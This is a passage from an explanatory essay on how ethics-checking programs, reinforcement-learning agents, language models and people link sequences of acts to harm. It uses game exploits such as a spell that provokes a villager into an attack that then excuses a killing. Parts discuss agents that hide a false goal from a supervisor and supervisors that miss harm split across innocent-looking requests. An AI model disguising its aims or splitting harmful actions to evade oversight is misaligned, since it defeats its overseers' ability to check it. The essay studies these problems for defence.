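To check the fourth condition, the program removes the people and things involved in the harm from its description of the world, then checks whether the benefit still follows. The researchers simulated a lever case and a pushing case, each with two people to save and one who would die. They valued each death at −1 and set γ to 0.5. Pulling the lever passed all four conditions. Pushing failed only the fourth, because nothing stops the trolley once the man is removed. No step of the check took much more than a second. The researchers supplied the premises that the agent ought to save the two people and believed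 this, and the program derived the agent's intention from them, so it did not have to discover the intention itself.

Removing the person instead of the effect gives a different answer about self-defence. If we remove the enraged villager from the description, nobody is in danger, so the villager's death is not a means to anyone's safety. The fourth condition therefore permits killing an attacker, which Lindner and colleagues' test for means forbids. But it also permits the killing at the end of the spell trick. To forbid that, the program would need either a record that the player intended the death or a rule against killing someone after provoking them.

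Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also sketched a simpler test for planning programs, in which one effect counts as a means to another if some act in the plan requires the first and a later act produces the second. In a workshop version of *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2018) showed that this test is too crude. In their example, a robot announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some. It then serves Bob, then Alice. Serving Bob requires that he wants tea, and Alice gets hers later, so the test wrongly implies that Bob's wanting tea was a means to Alice's having it.

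### Training an agent not to cause harm

The do-no-harm principle shares a weakness with the but-for test, because it allows a plan whose harm would have happened anyway. *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* (Herlau, 2022) addresses this problem for agents that learn by trial and error.

In Herlau's example, a camper in a dry forest can light a fire at a safe site, which earns a reward of 10, or at an unsafe site, which is easier to reach and earns 20. A fire at the unsafe site burns down the forest, which carries a penalty of 100. But an arsonist will burn down the forest sooner or later anyway, so the total is −90 for camping safely and −80 for camping unsafely. An agent that maximises reward therefore learns to burn down the forest.

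Herlau's agent pays the cost only to the extent that it is to blame. When the forest burns, the program uses a causal model to find the actual causes. It uses an older version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, which lets us imagine that the arsonist did nothing, so unsafe camping counts as a cause even though the forest was doomed. For each cause, the program then calculates

blame = 1 − *T*(act) / *T*(longest delay)

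where *T*(act) is the expected number of steps until the cause occurs, given what the agent did, and *T*(longest delay) is the number if the agent had put it off as long as possible. The agent loses 100 times the highest blame it has for any of the causes. Behaving well after a reckless act does not remove the blame unless the agent makes the situation safe again.

| | Agent that avoids blame | Ordinary learning agent |
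|---|---|---|
| Average total when acts always work | −90.0 | −80.0 |
| Average total when acts sometimes fail | −90.6 | −82.3 |

The agent that avoided blame learned to camp safely. When actions always succeeded, its estimated blame was 0.99 for an unsafe campfire and 0.002 for the arson. If it could have delayed the arsonist, perhaps by calling the police, the formula would have given it some blame for not doing so.

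These results come from one very small environment. The designer supplied the causal model and decided that the fire was the harm, so the agent learned only which parts of the model it could influence. In the spell case, an agent trained to avoid causing a villager's death would have a reason not to defend itself against a villager enraged by someone else, so the designer would again need to define the harm, this time by who provoked the attack.

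*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) deals with plans whose results depend on chance. It judges a policy by the regret each possible outcome would cause, and tests this on the case of a person who has lost their insulin. In the settlement case, we would ask whether the negotiator should have chosen differently if the result was a lasting peace, and again if it was a massacre. If refusing to negotiate would probably have led to a bloody siege, the negotiator has limited reason to regret the choice even after a massacre. But an honest and a malicious negotiator follow the same policy, so the method would not distinguish them unless it also evaluated their aims. The amount of computation grows exponentially, and the paper recommends the method only for small problems.

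### Who supplies the model?

All these methods rely on someone to describe the world and say what is bad in it. A program can help with the second task. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) presents a prototype in which an expert supplies the planning problem and general principles such as privacy, and a language model drafts specific rules. The expert reviews and ranks the rules before a planner uses them. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a similar review for a care robot, in which academic experts judged whether each rule was clear and correct and whether any were missing. Under one refinement, the robot asks before acting when a user wants the door closed for privacy but the room is too warm. Such reviews can find gaps, but reviewers who have never heard of the spell trick may not think of a rule against it.

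The result of a check also depends on how the rules are written. Lindner and colleagues judge only the final state, so an agent that poisons someone and then gives them the antidote has done no harm by their definition. They suggest adding a fact that becomes true when a harm occurs and stays true afterwards. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) instead expresses values in a logic of time. A designer could use it to write "never enrage a villager and later kill that villager while the rage lasts", which forbids the spell trick directly.

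Even the way a model defines ordinary acts can change the verdict. Benninger (2018), in *Moral Planning*, tested the do-no-harm principle on a version of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes crates onto marked squares. In one puzzle, a crate starts on a railway track, and the plan is to push a different crate. If the model has a general act "move right", leaving out one step makes the player accidentally push the first crate off the track, which prevents a train crash. The program therefore rejects the plan. If the model has a separate act for each pair of squares, leaving out that step makes the later moves impossible, and the program approves the plan. Benninger treats the approval as the mistake, but it is doubtful that the plan caused the crash, because it did not put the crate on the track.

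### What an exact check costs

Benninger's puzzles also show how quickly the computation can grow. An ordinary planner solved one of them in 5 steps by killing a cat. The plan that spared the cat took 22 steps, so it has 2²², or 4,194,304, partial versions. Even so, the program that checked only finished plans took less than a second, because the final state contained no harm, so there was nothing to check. When Benninger added a train crash that nobody could prevent, the same program took about 14 minutes, and the other exact methods ran for more than an hour without finding a solution.

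The program can usually reject a harmful plan quickly, because the first alternative it tries is doing nothing, and that often avoids the harm. It takes much longer to approve a plan when some harm is unavoidable, since it must try every combination to confirm that the plan did not cause it. A robot working in a hospital or at the scene of an accident would often face unavoidable harm.

Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, use a test that needs less computation because the program goes through the plan only once. Under this test, a plan causes a harm if the harm holds at the end and is a direct effect of some act in the plan. But the direct effect of luring the creatures is only that they are in the den. If the model treats their attack as a separate event, the plan passes because the test,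 like Fallout 3, doesn't connect the luring to the harm.

### Aims that the plan leaves out

The false goal in the spell case is the hardest of these problems to fix with a better model. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give the example of two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. The doctrine of double effect forbids that car's act and permits the other's, although the acts look identical. A checker therefore needs access to the system's intentions as well as its plan.

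A supervisor can learn more by questioning the plan. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020) proposes a system that explains why one plan is worse than another. In its example, a care robot plans to get an elderly man to exercise by falsely telling him that he will lose the robot if he does not stay healthy. A supervisor asks why the robot doesn't beg him instead. The system adds begging to the planning problem as a constraint, produces a new plan and compares the two. It reports that the first plan is impermissible because lying is bad, and that the second is permissible because begging is not bad.

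A 2022 study by Krarup and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people understand a robot's principles. They recruited 300 people and analysed the answers of 245. Participants read a robot's verdict on the lever case and a reason for it based on one of three principles, then predicted its verdict on the footbridge case. Their predictions varied with the principle, so they had learned something from the explanation. Explanations that also discussed the alternative did not help significantly more, perhaps because people work out the comparison themselves. The study covered a single decision, so it does not show whether explanations help with long plans.

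If an agent claims to be testing the Frenzy spell, a supervisor could use the same method and ask for a plan that leaves out the killing. An agent whose only goal is to test the spell should be able to find one, such as casting the spell from behind a locked gate. If it can't, testing is probably not its real goal. The method works only if the agent answers using the goal it actually plans with. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord conclude that nobody can verify a system whose inner workings are hidden, because asking what it intends means trusting it to answer honestly.

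## How well do people and current AI systems link the acts?

A judge who excuses the spell trick may have missed that the player's spell made the villager attack, or may have noticed but given it too little weight. Oblivion fails in the first way because its morality system doesn't record what caused the villager's rage. Recording the cause would fix that, but it wouldn't help a judge who sees the link and underrates it. Psychological experiments often describe the whole chain of events and ask for a rating, so they are better at showing how people weigh a link than whether people would notice it on their own.

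### Which act in a chain gets the blame?

Lagnado and Channon (2008), in *Judgments of cause and blame*, gave people sequences of events that ended badly and asked them to rate how much each key event caused the outcome and how blameworthy it was. In the first experiment, which varied the type of event and its place in the chain, people rated intentional acts as more causal and more blameworthy than unintentional acts and physical events. They also rated later events higher than earlier ones. The second experiment also varied foreseeability, and people gave highly foreseeable acts higher ratings on both scales.

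Foreseeability's effect on causal ratings is harder to explain than its effect on blame, because what someone could foresee doesn't change what happened. Wright's three-stage legal inquiry treats contribution to an injury as a purely factual matter, but these participants did not judge it separately from blame. Lagnado and Channon think their results fit best with the psychologist Mark Alicke's theory that the urge to blame someone influences judgements of cause and intent. If designers trained a morality system on people's causal ratings, those ratings would already reflect some blame, which the system might then count twice.

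In an experiment in *Selecting explanations from causal chains* (Hilton, McClure and Sutton, 2010), participants tended to pick the most recent cause when the chain consisted of physical events. But when the earlier cause was a human action, they traced the outcome back through the recent cause to that action. In a second experiment, people's choices followed sufficiency (whether a cause was enough to produce the outcome) more closely than covariation (how closely the presence or absence of the outcome matches that of the cause). Sufficiency explained only part of the preference for voluntary acts.

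In the luring case, people would probably trace the ghouls' deaths to the player, because the nearest cause is an attack by beasts and the player's deliberate act led to it. The same habit of tracing a death back to a deliberate act could mislead them in the spell case, where the nearest cause of death is already a deliberate human act. They may stop at the killing if they ask why the villager died, but asking why the villager attacked would lead them back through the rage to the spell. A program that searches backwards finds the spell only if it also traces the causes of the justification, and people may need the same prompt.

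People's answers also depend on whether they are asked about wrongness or blame. Cushman (2008) found that people judge whether an act is wrong or permissible mainly by the agent's mental states, but judge blame and punishment by both those mental states and the agent's causal connection to the harm. Most people would therefore probably say that the malicious negotiator in the settlement case acted wrongly, even though the honest negotiator did exactly the same things. Thomson and Scanlon disagree, and this result doesn't refute them. Scanlon argued that people confuse whether an act is permissible with what it shows about the agent.

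Cushman also found that people blame a failed attempt to cause harm less if the harm then happens in some other way than if it doesn't happen at all. Suppose a player leads creatures towards the ghouls' den, but the roof collapses and kills the ghouls first. On this evidence, people would blame the player less than if the creatures had got lost and the ghouls had survived, even though the attempt is the same and the player causes no deaths in either case. Perhaps finding another cause for the deaths draws attention away from the attempt. If so, people may overlook a plan because they have correctly worked out that it did not cause the harm.

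### Guessing the purpose of a choice

To recognise a plan, people have to infer what an agent was trying to do. Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, studied this with 100 people recruited online. In each story, a man called Hank diverts a runaway trolley from a main track to a side track. Each track holds either Hank's brother or one, two or five strangers, and the study used 11 combinations. Participants said whether diverting the trolley was permissible, whether Hank did it to kill the people on the side track, and whether he did it to save the people on the main track.

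In every combination, people were more likely to think that Hank meant to save than that he meant to kill. They were most suspicious when he saved no more people than he killed, or when he sent the trolley towards his brother. If he sacrificed two strangers to save one, they inferred that he wanted to kill the two and judged the act highly impermissible. If the one he saved was his brother, they judged it permissible. Two people die in both cases, but wanting to save his brother is an innocent explanation. An observer of the spell trick might similarly ask whether the player was just testing a new spell.

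The researchers built a model of these judgements. It infers intention by the kind of inverse planning described earlier, then combines the result with the number of lives saved:

permissibility = 0.8 × intention score + 0.2 × lives score

intention score = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(0.3 − *q*)))

lives score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3*d*))

Here *q* is the probability that Hank meant to harm someone, and *d* is the number of lives saved minus the number lost. Suppose he diverts the trolley from five people to one, so *d* is 4 and the lives score is 0.77. If an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that he meant harm, the intention score is 0.80 and permissibility is also about 0.80. If the observer thinks the chance is 50%, permissibility falls to 0.31, even though the outcome is the same.

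The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with participants' average answers. The model had five adjustable parameters, but a version with three did nearly as well, at 0.95. Matching the averages does not show that any individual participant reasoned this way.

This experiment measures whether people see a purpose behind one act and how they weigh it, but not whether they can link two acts. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues devised a case that would test this. One person is on the main track, five are on a side track, and a branch off the side track is empty. The first switch sends the trolley towards the five, and a second can then send it down the empty branch. The first act looks terrible alone but is part of a plan that saves everyone, the reverse of the spell trick. Their model infers that an agent who throws the first switch also intends to throw the second. They expected people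 to make the same inference but left testing this to future work.

### Harm done through someone else

In 2005 the drug company Merck sold the rights to two cancer drugs to a smaller company, Ovation, which raised the price. Some patients' monthly costs rose from $160 to $1,100. *Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (Paharia, Kassam and colleagues, 2009) reports a series of experiments based on this case. Participants read about a company that either did something harmful itself or sold a product or property to another company that did something worse. They rated the first company's behaviour from 1 (not at all unethical) to 10 (very unethical). Other participants read both versions and compared them on a scale from −5 to 5, where a positive number means selling was worse.

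| Subject | People | Company acts itself | Company sells, buyer does worse | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a cancer drug | 150 | 6.85 | 5.05 | 0.94 |
| Toxic waste on building land | 165 | 7.09 | 5.80 | 1.17 |
| Pollution from a coal plant | 69 | 6.92 | 5.21 | 2.81 |

In the drug case, the company either raised the price of a pill from $3 to $9 or sold the rights to a buyer that raised the price to $15. People who read only one version judged the company more leniently when it sold the rights, but people who read both thought selling was worse. Most participants in the second and third experiments were recruited around Harvard University, but the first experiment recruited online and had the same pattern.

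The seller might not have known what the buyer would do, which would be a good reason for leniency. To test this, the researchers made the final price $9 in every version and stated what the company knew or controlled. They gave one group a single version each and another group all four.

| What the company does | Rating by people who read one version (518 people) | Rating by people who read all four (43 people) |
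|---|---|---|
| Raises the price itself | 7.45 | 5.92 |
| Sells the drug, and the buyer raises the price | 5.85 | 4.56 |
| Sells the drug, knowing the buyer will raise the price | 6.35 | 5.77 |
| Pays another company to sell it at the higher price | 6.62 | 5.76 |

Among people who read only one version, stating that the company knew about and controlled the price rise closed about half of the gap between judgments of acting directly and judgments of selling. People who read all four versions were lenient only when the company's knowledge and control were unclear. Those who read one version that stated the link therefore gave it too little weight.

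Another experiment, with 142 people, suggests that participants could recognise a possible plan but didn't think of it until someone mentioned it. Some read that the company might have sold the drug to avoid bad publicity before they rated its behaviour, and their average rating was 5.42. Others read this only after rating, and their average was 4.40. A company that raised the price itself was rated 6.36. When asked how influential the motive was, the two groups gave similar answers.

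The leniency may extend to people's own choices. Paharia and colleagues asked 743 people how likely they would be to hire a cleaner for $7 an hour, or a cleaning firm for $6.50 per hour of a cleaner's work, when a living wage was about $8 an hour. People who saw only one offer were slightly more willing to use the firm, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. People who saw both preferred to hire the cleaner directly.

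Edward Royzman and Jonathan Baron found in 2002 that people judge harm more leniently when it is a by-product of an act than when the act causes it directly. They compared pulling someone in front of you to stop a bullet with jumping aside so that the bullet hits the person behind. Ziano, Wang and colleagues replicated this finding in *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, with preregistered studies of 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 Americans online. However, their studies concern a less direct physical route to harm, not the use of another agent.

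### Harm that grows gradually

People might also miss a wrong because it develops slowly. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reports four experiments on this. Participants looked at photographs of a jar of pennies and approved or rejected someone else's estimate of its value. In the first experiment, to approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the truth.

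The jar always held about $10. One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then a jump to $14. The other group saw estimates rise by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. From the eleventh round on, both groups saw the same inflated estimates.

| Experiment | People | Approved after a gradual rise | Approved after a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Approving high estimates pays more | 76 | 52% | 24% |
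| 2. Same payments, two rounds only | 74 | 43% | 12% |
| 3. Same payments as in 1 | 73 | 56% | 32% |
| 3. Fixed payment | 75 | 31% | 16% |
| 4. Spotting false estimates pays more | 65 | 19% | 3% |

In the second experiment, participants then valued some jars themselves, averaging $11.14 after a gradual rise and $10.23 after a jump. This suggested that some of them had stopped seeing the exaggeration rather than just tolerating it.

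These results are no longer good evidence. Max Bazerman wrote in February 2025 that a direct replication of a representative study had not confirmed the original results. He said that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims" and no longer stood by them, and that he had never had access to the raw data. His statement appears on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors report on the data behind their joint papers. In a separate study of financial reporting, *Why financial executives do bad things*, auditors who judged executives' decisions did not react to whether the misconduct had developed gradually.

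The wider literature gives little reason to assume that the effect is real. *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research* (Bartoš) analysed 286 statistical results from 99 articles and estimated that few would replicate. It also indicated that many studies were missing from the published record.

Even if the effect were real, the jar task would differ from the spell trick, where each step passes when judged alone. In the jar task's gradual condition, every estimate from the fourth round onwards was more than 10% too high. An approver who forgot the earlier rounds and compared each estimate with its own photograph could catch the exaggeration. Judging each act alone works better in this task because earlier acts may change the judge's idea of what is normal. A morality system should therefore use the history to trace causes without treating whatever happened before as acceptable.

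### Would people catch the two tricks?

None of these experiments used the spell or luring case, so applying their results to it is a guess. Someone who knew that the player had led creatures into the ghouls' den would probably hold the player responsible, but might judge the player a little less harshly than one who killed the ghouls by hand. This reduction in blame could be smaller than in the experiments on companies, because a buyer who can choose whether to raise a price is easier to blame than a beast.

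Someone who watched the whole spell trick would probably see the link too, because the spell and the attack are close together. The players who wrote guides to Oblivion clearly understood how one led to the other, but they already had the plan in mind. A bystander who had never heard of the trick would have to work it out. One who arrived after the spell would see only self-defence, and being better at weighing links would not help, because they would not know the spell had been cast.

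The experiments on companies also suggest that comparing the indirect act with the direct one can reduce leniency. A judge could ask how the spell trick differs from killing a peaceful villager directly. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention benefits from the same comparison.

Suggesting a motive is riskier. It raised the ratings in the drug experiment by about one point, even though participants read only that the motive was possible. No company in the experiment had a clearly innocent reason to sell, so the results don't show whether people would have become just as suspicious of an honest seller. The case of Lucia de Berk shows the danger of investigators examining a series of events with a suspect already in mind.

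### Language models and short stories

In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared language models' judgements with people's. They took 206 stories from 24 cognitive science papers and collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each. In 144 of the stories, the question was whether someone or something caused an outcome, and in the other 62, it was whether an act was morally permissible.

In one story, a merry-go-round horse can hold only one child. Suzy is on it when Billy, who isn't allowed to get on, climbs on too, and the horse breaks. It wouldn't have broken under either child alone, but people tend to say that Billy caused the damage because he broke a rule. The researchers labelled each story with features known to affect people's answers. For causal questions, these included whether an agent knew what they were doing, whether they acted or failed to act, and whether an event came early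 or late. For moral questions, they included whether a harm was a means or a side effect and whether it was avoidable.

They counted a story as "yes" if more than 60% of people said yes, "no" if fewer than 40% did, and "ambiguous" otherwise. They then checked how often a model gave the matching answer.

| Model or method | Match on causal stories | Match on moral stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (davinci-v2) | 37.8% | 32.3% |
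| GPT-3.5 (davinci-v3) | 41.3% | 20.2% |
| Claude 1 | 36.1% | 37.1% |
| GPT-4 | 43.1% | 41.9% |
| Always giving the commonest label | 34.7% | 46.8% |

The last row is calculated from the number of stories with each label. A program that answered "ambiguous" to every moral story would have matched people more often than GPT-4 did. GPT-4 did better on the stories where people mostly agreed. Given a random "yes" story and a random "no" story, it would have ranked them correctly by permissibility 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For causal stories, it would have done so 61% of the time.

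Nie and colleagues also measured how much each feature of a story changed the answers, and found that the models weighted the features quite differently from people, even when overall agreement had improved. The second GPT-3.5 model in the table, which was trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, matched people better on causal stories but worse on moral ones. When the researchers told the first GPT-3.5 model to answer the moral questions as various characters, its answers matched people's 37.1% of the time with the best persona and 18.5% with the worst.

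These scores are out of date, because current models are far more capable than any of those tested. But a more capable model won't necessarily weigh a link as people do, or as it should. A model that copied people perfectly would also copy their leniency towards harm done through others. Nie and colleagues similarly call their measure "agreement" instead of "accuracy" because higher agreement is not necessarily better.

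The test mainly measures how well a model weighs the details it is given. The causal stories averaged 162 words and the moral ones about 73, and their details were chosen to make a particular feature matter. A model did not have to find one important spell among thousands of ordinary acts.

### Agents in moral dilemmas

A system may also have to act on its moral judgements over several steps. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests this in 98 small virtual worlds based on the trolley problem. An agent moves around a grid and can pull levers and push people, animals or robots. It loses 1 point per step, gains 100 for reaching its goal and loses 100 if it is harmed. Harm to others doesn't affect this score. A separate morality score measures how well the agent follows a ranked list of norms.

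In one world, a trolley will kill five people if the agent does nothing. The agent can divert it towards three others, or push one bystander in front of it to save the five. Suppose the two norms are to avoid harming someone by pushing them and to minimise deaths. The morality score is a weighted average of how well the agent satisfies each norm, with weights of 200 for the higher norm and 1 for the lower.

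| What the agent does | Deaths | Score if avoiding personal harm ranks first | Score if minimising deaths ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Diverts the trolley | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Pushes the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Under the first ranking, an agent that lets five people die scores almost as well as one that saves two lives by diverting the trolley. The overall score can therefore hide a serious failure on a lower-ranked norm, but the benchmark also reports a score for each norm, which would reveal the failure.

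The morality score can depend on everything the agent does in an episode, so a designer could write a norm that forbids the spell trick as a whole. For training, the benchmark can also turn the events at each step into a penalty, which the agent learns to keep low. The code that calculates the penalty keeps track of the episode, so it could assign a higher penalty to a killing that follows the agent's own spell.

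But the agent would also need to remember its own acts. It observes where everyone is, who has been harmed, and how the levers and rail switches are set, but gets no record of who did what.

Rosen and colleagues tested standard methods of safe reinforcement learning, which maximise reward while keeping costs below a limit, and report that they had key limitations. The test partly measures whether an agent can see links, because the agent has to learn what follows from pulling a lever. But the designer has already decided which events matter, and the program reports them at every step, so the agent never has to discover that two seemingly innocent acts add up to a violation.

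### A test that separates the two failures

Nie and colleagues' stories and Rosen and colleagues' virtual worlds do not require a system to find a hidden link in a long record of someone else's acts. AI systems that supervise others need this ability, because a supervisor that judges each request separately can miss that the requests are harmful together. A tester could adapt the method of the drug experiment, which added one fact at a time to see what changed people's judgements. The table shows how we would expect three kinds of judge to rule on the killing.

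| What the judge receives | Sees and weighs the link | Misses the link | Sees the link but discounts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The killing alone, with the villager attacking | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| The whole record of the spell trick | Wrong | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| The whole record, plus a sentence saying that the player's spell caused the attack | Wrong | Wrong | Acceptable |
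| A whole record in which a rival cast the spell | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

The third row distinguishes a judge who missed the link from one who discounted it. Without the last row, a judge who condemned any killing that followed a spell, whoever cast it, would appear to understand the trick. As a control, the tester should also add a true but irrelevant sentence, such as one saying that the player had bought bread. The tester could then measure how well a system detects links by placing the same three acts among ten, a hundred or a thousand ordinary ones and noting when the verdict changes.
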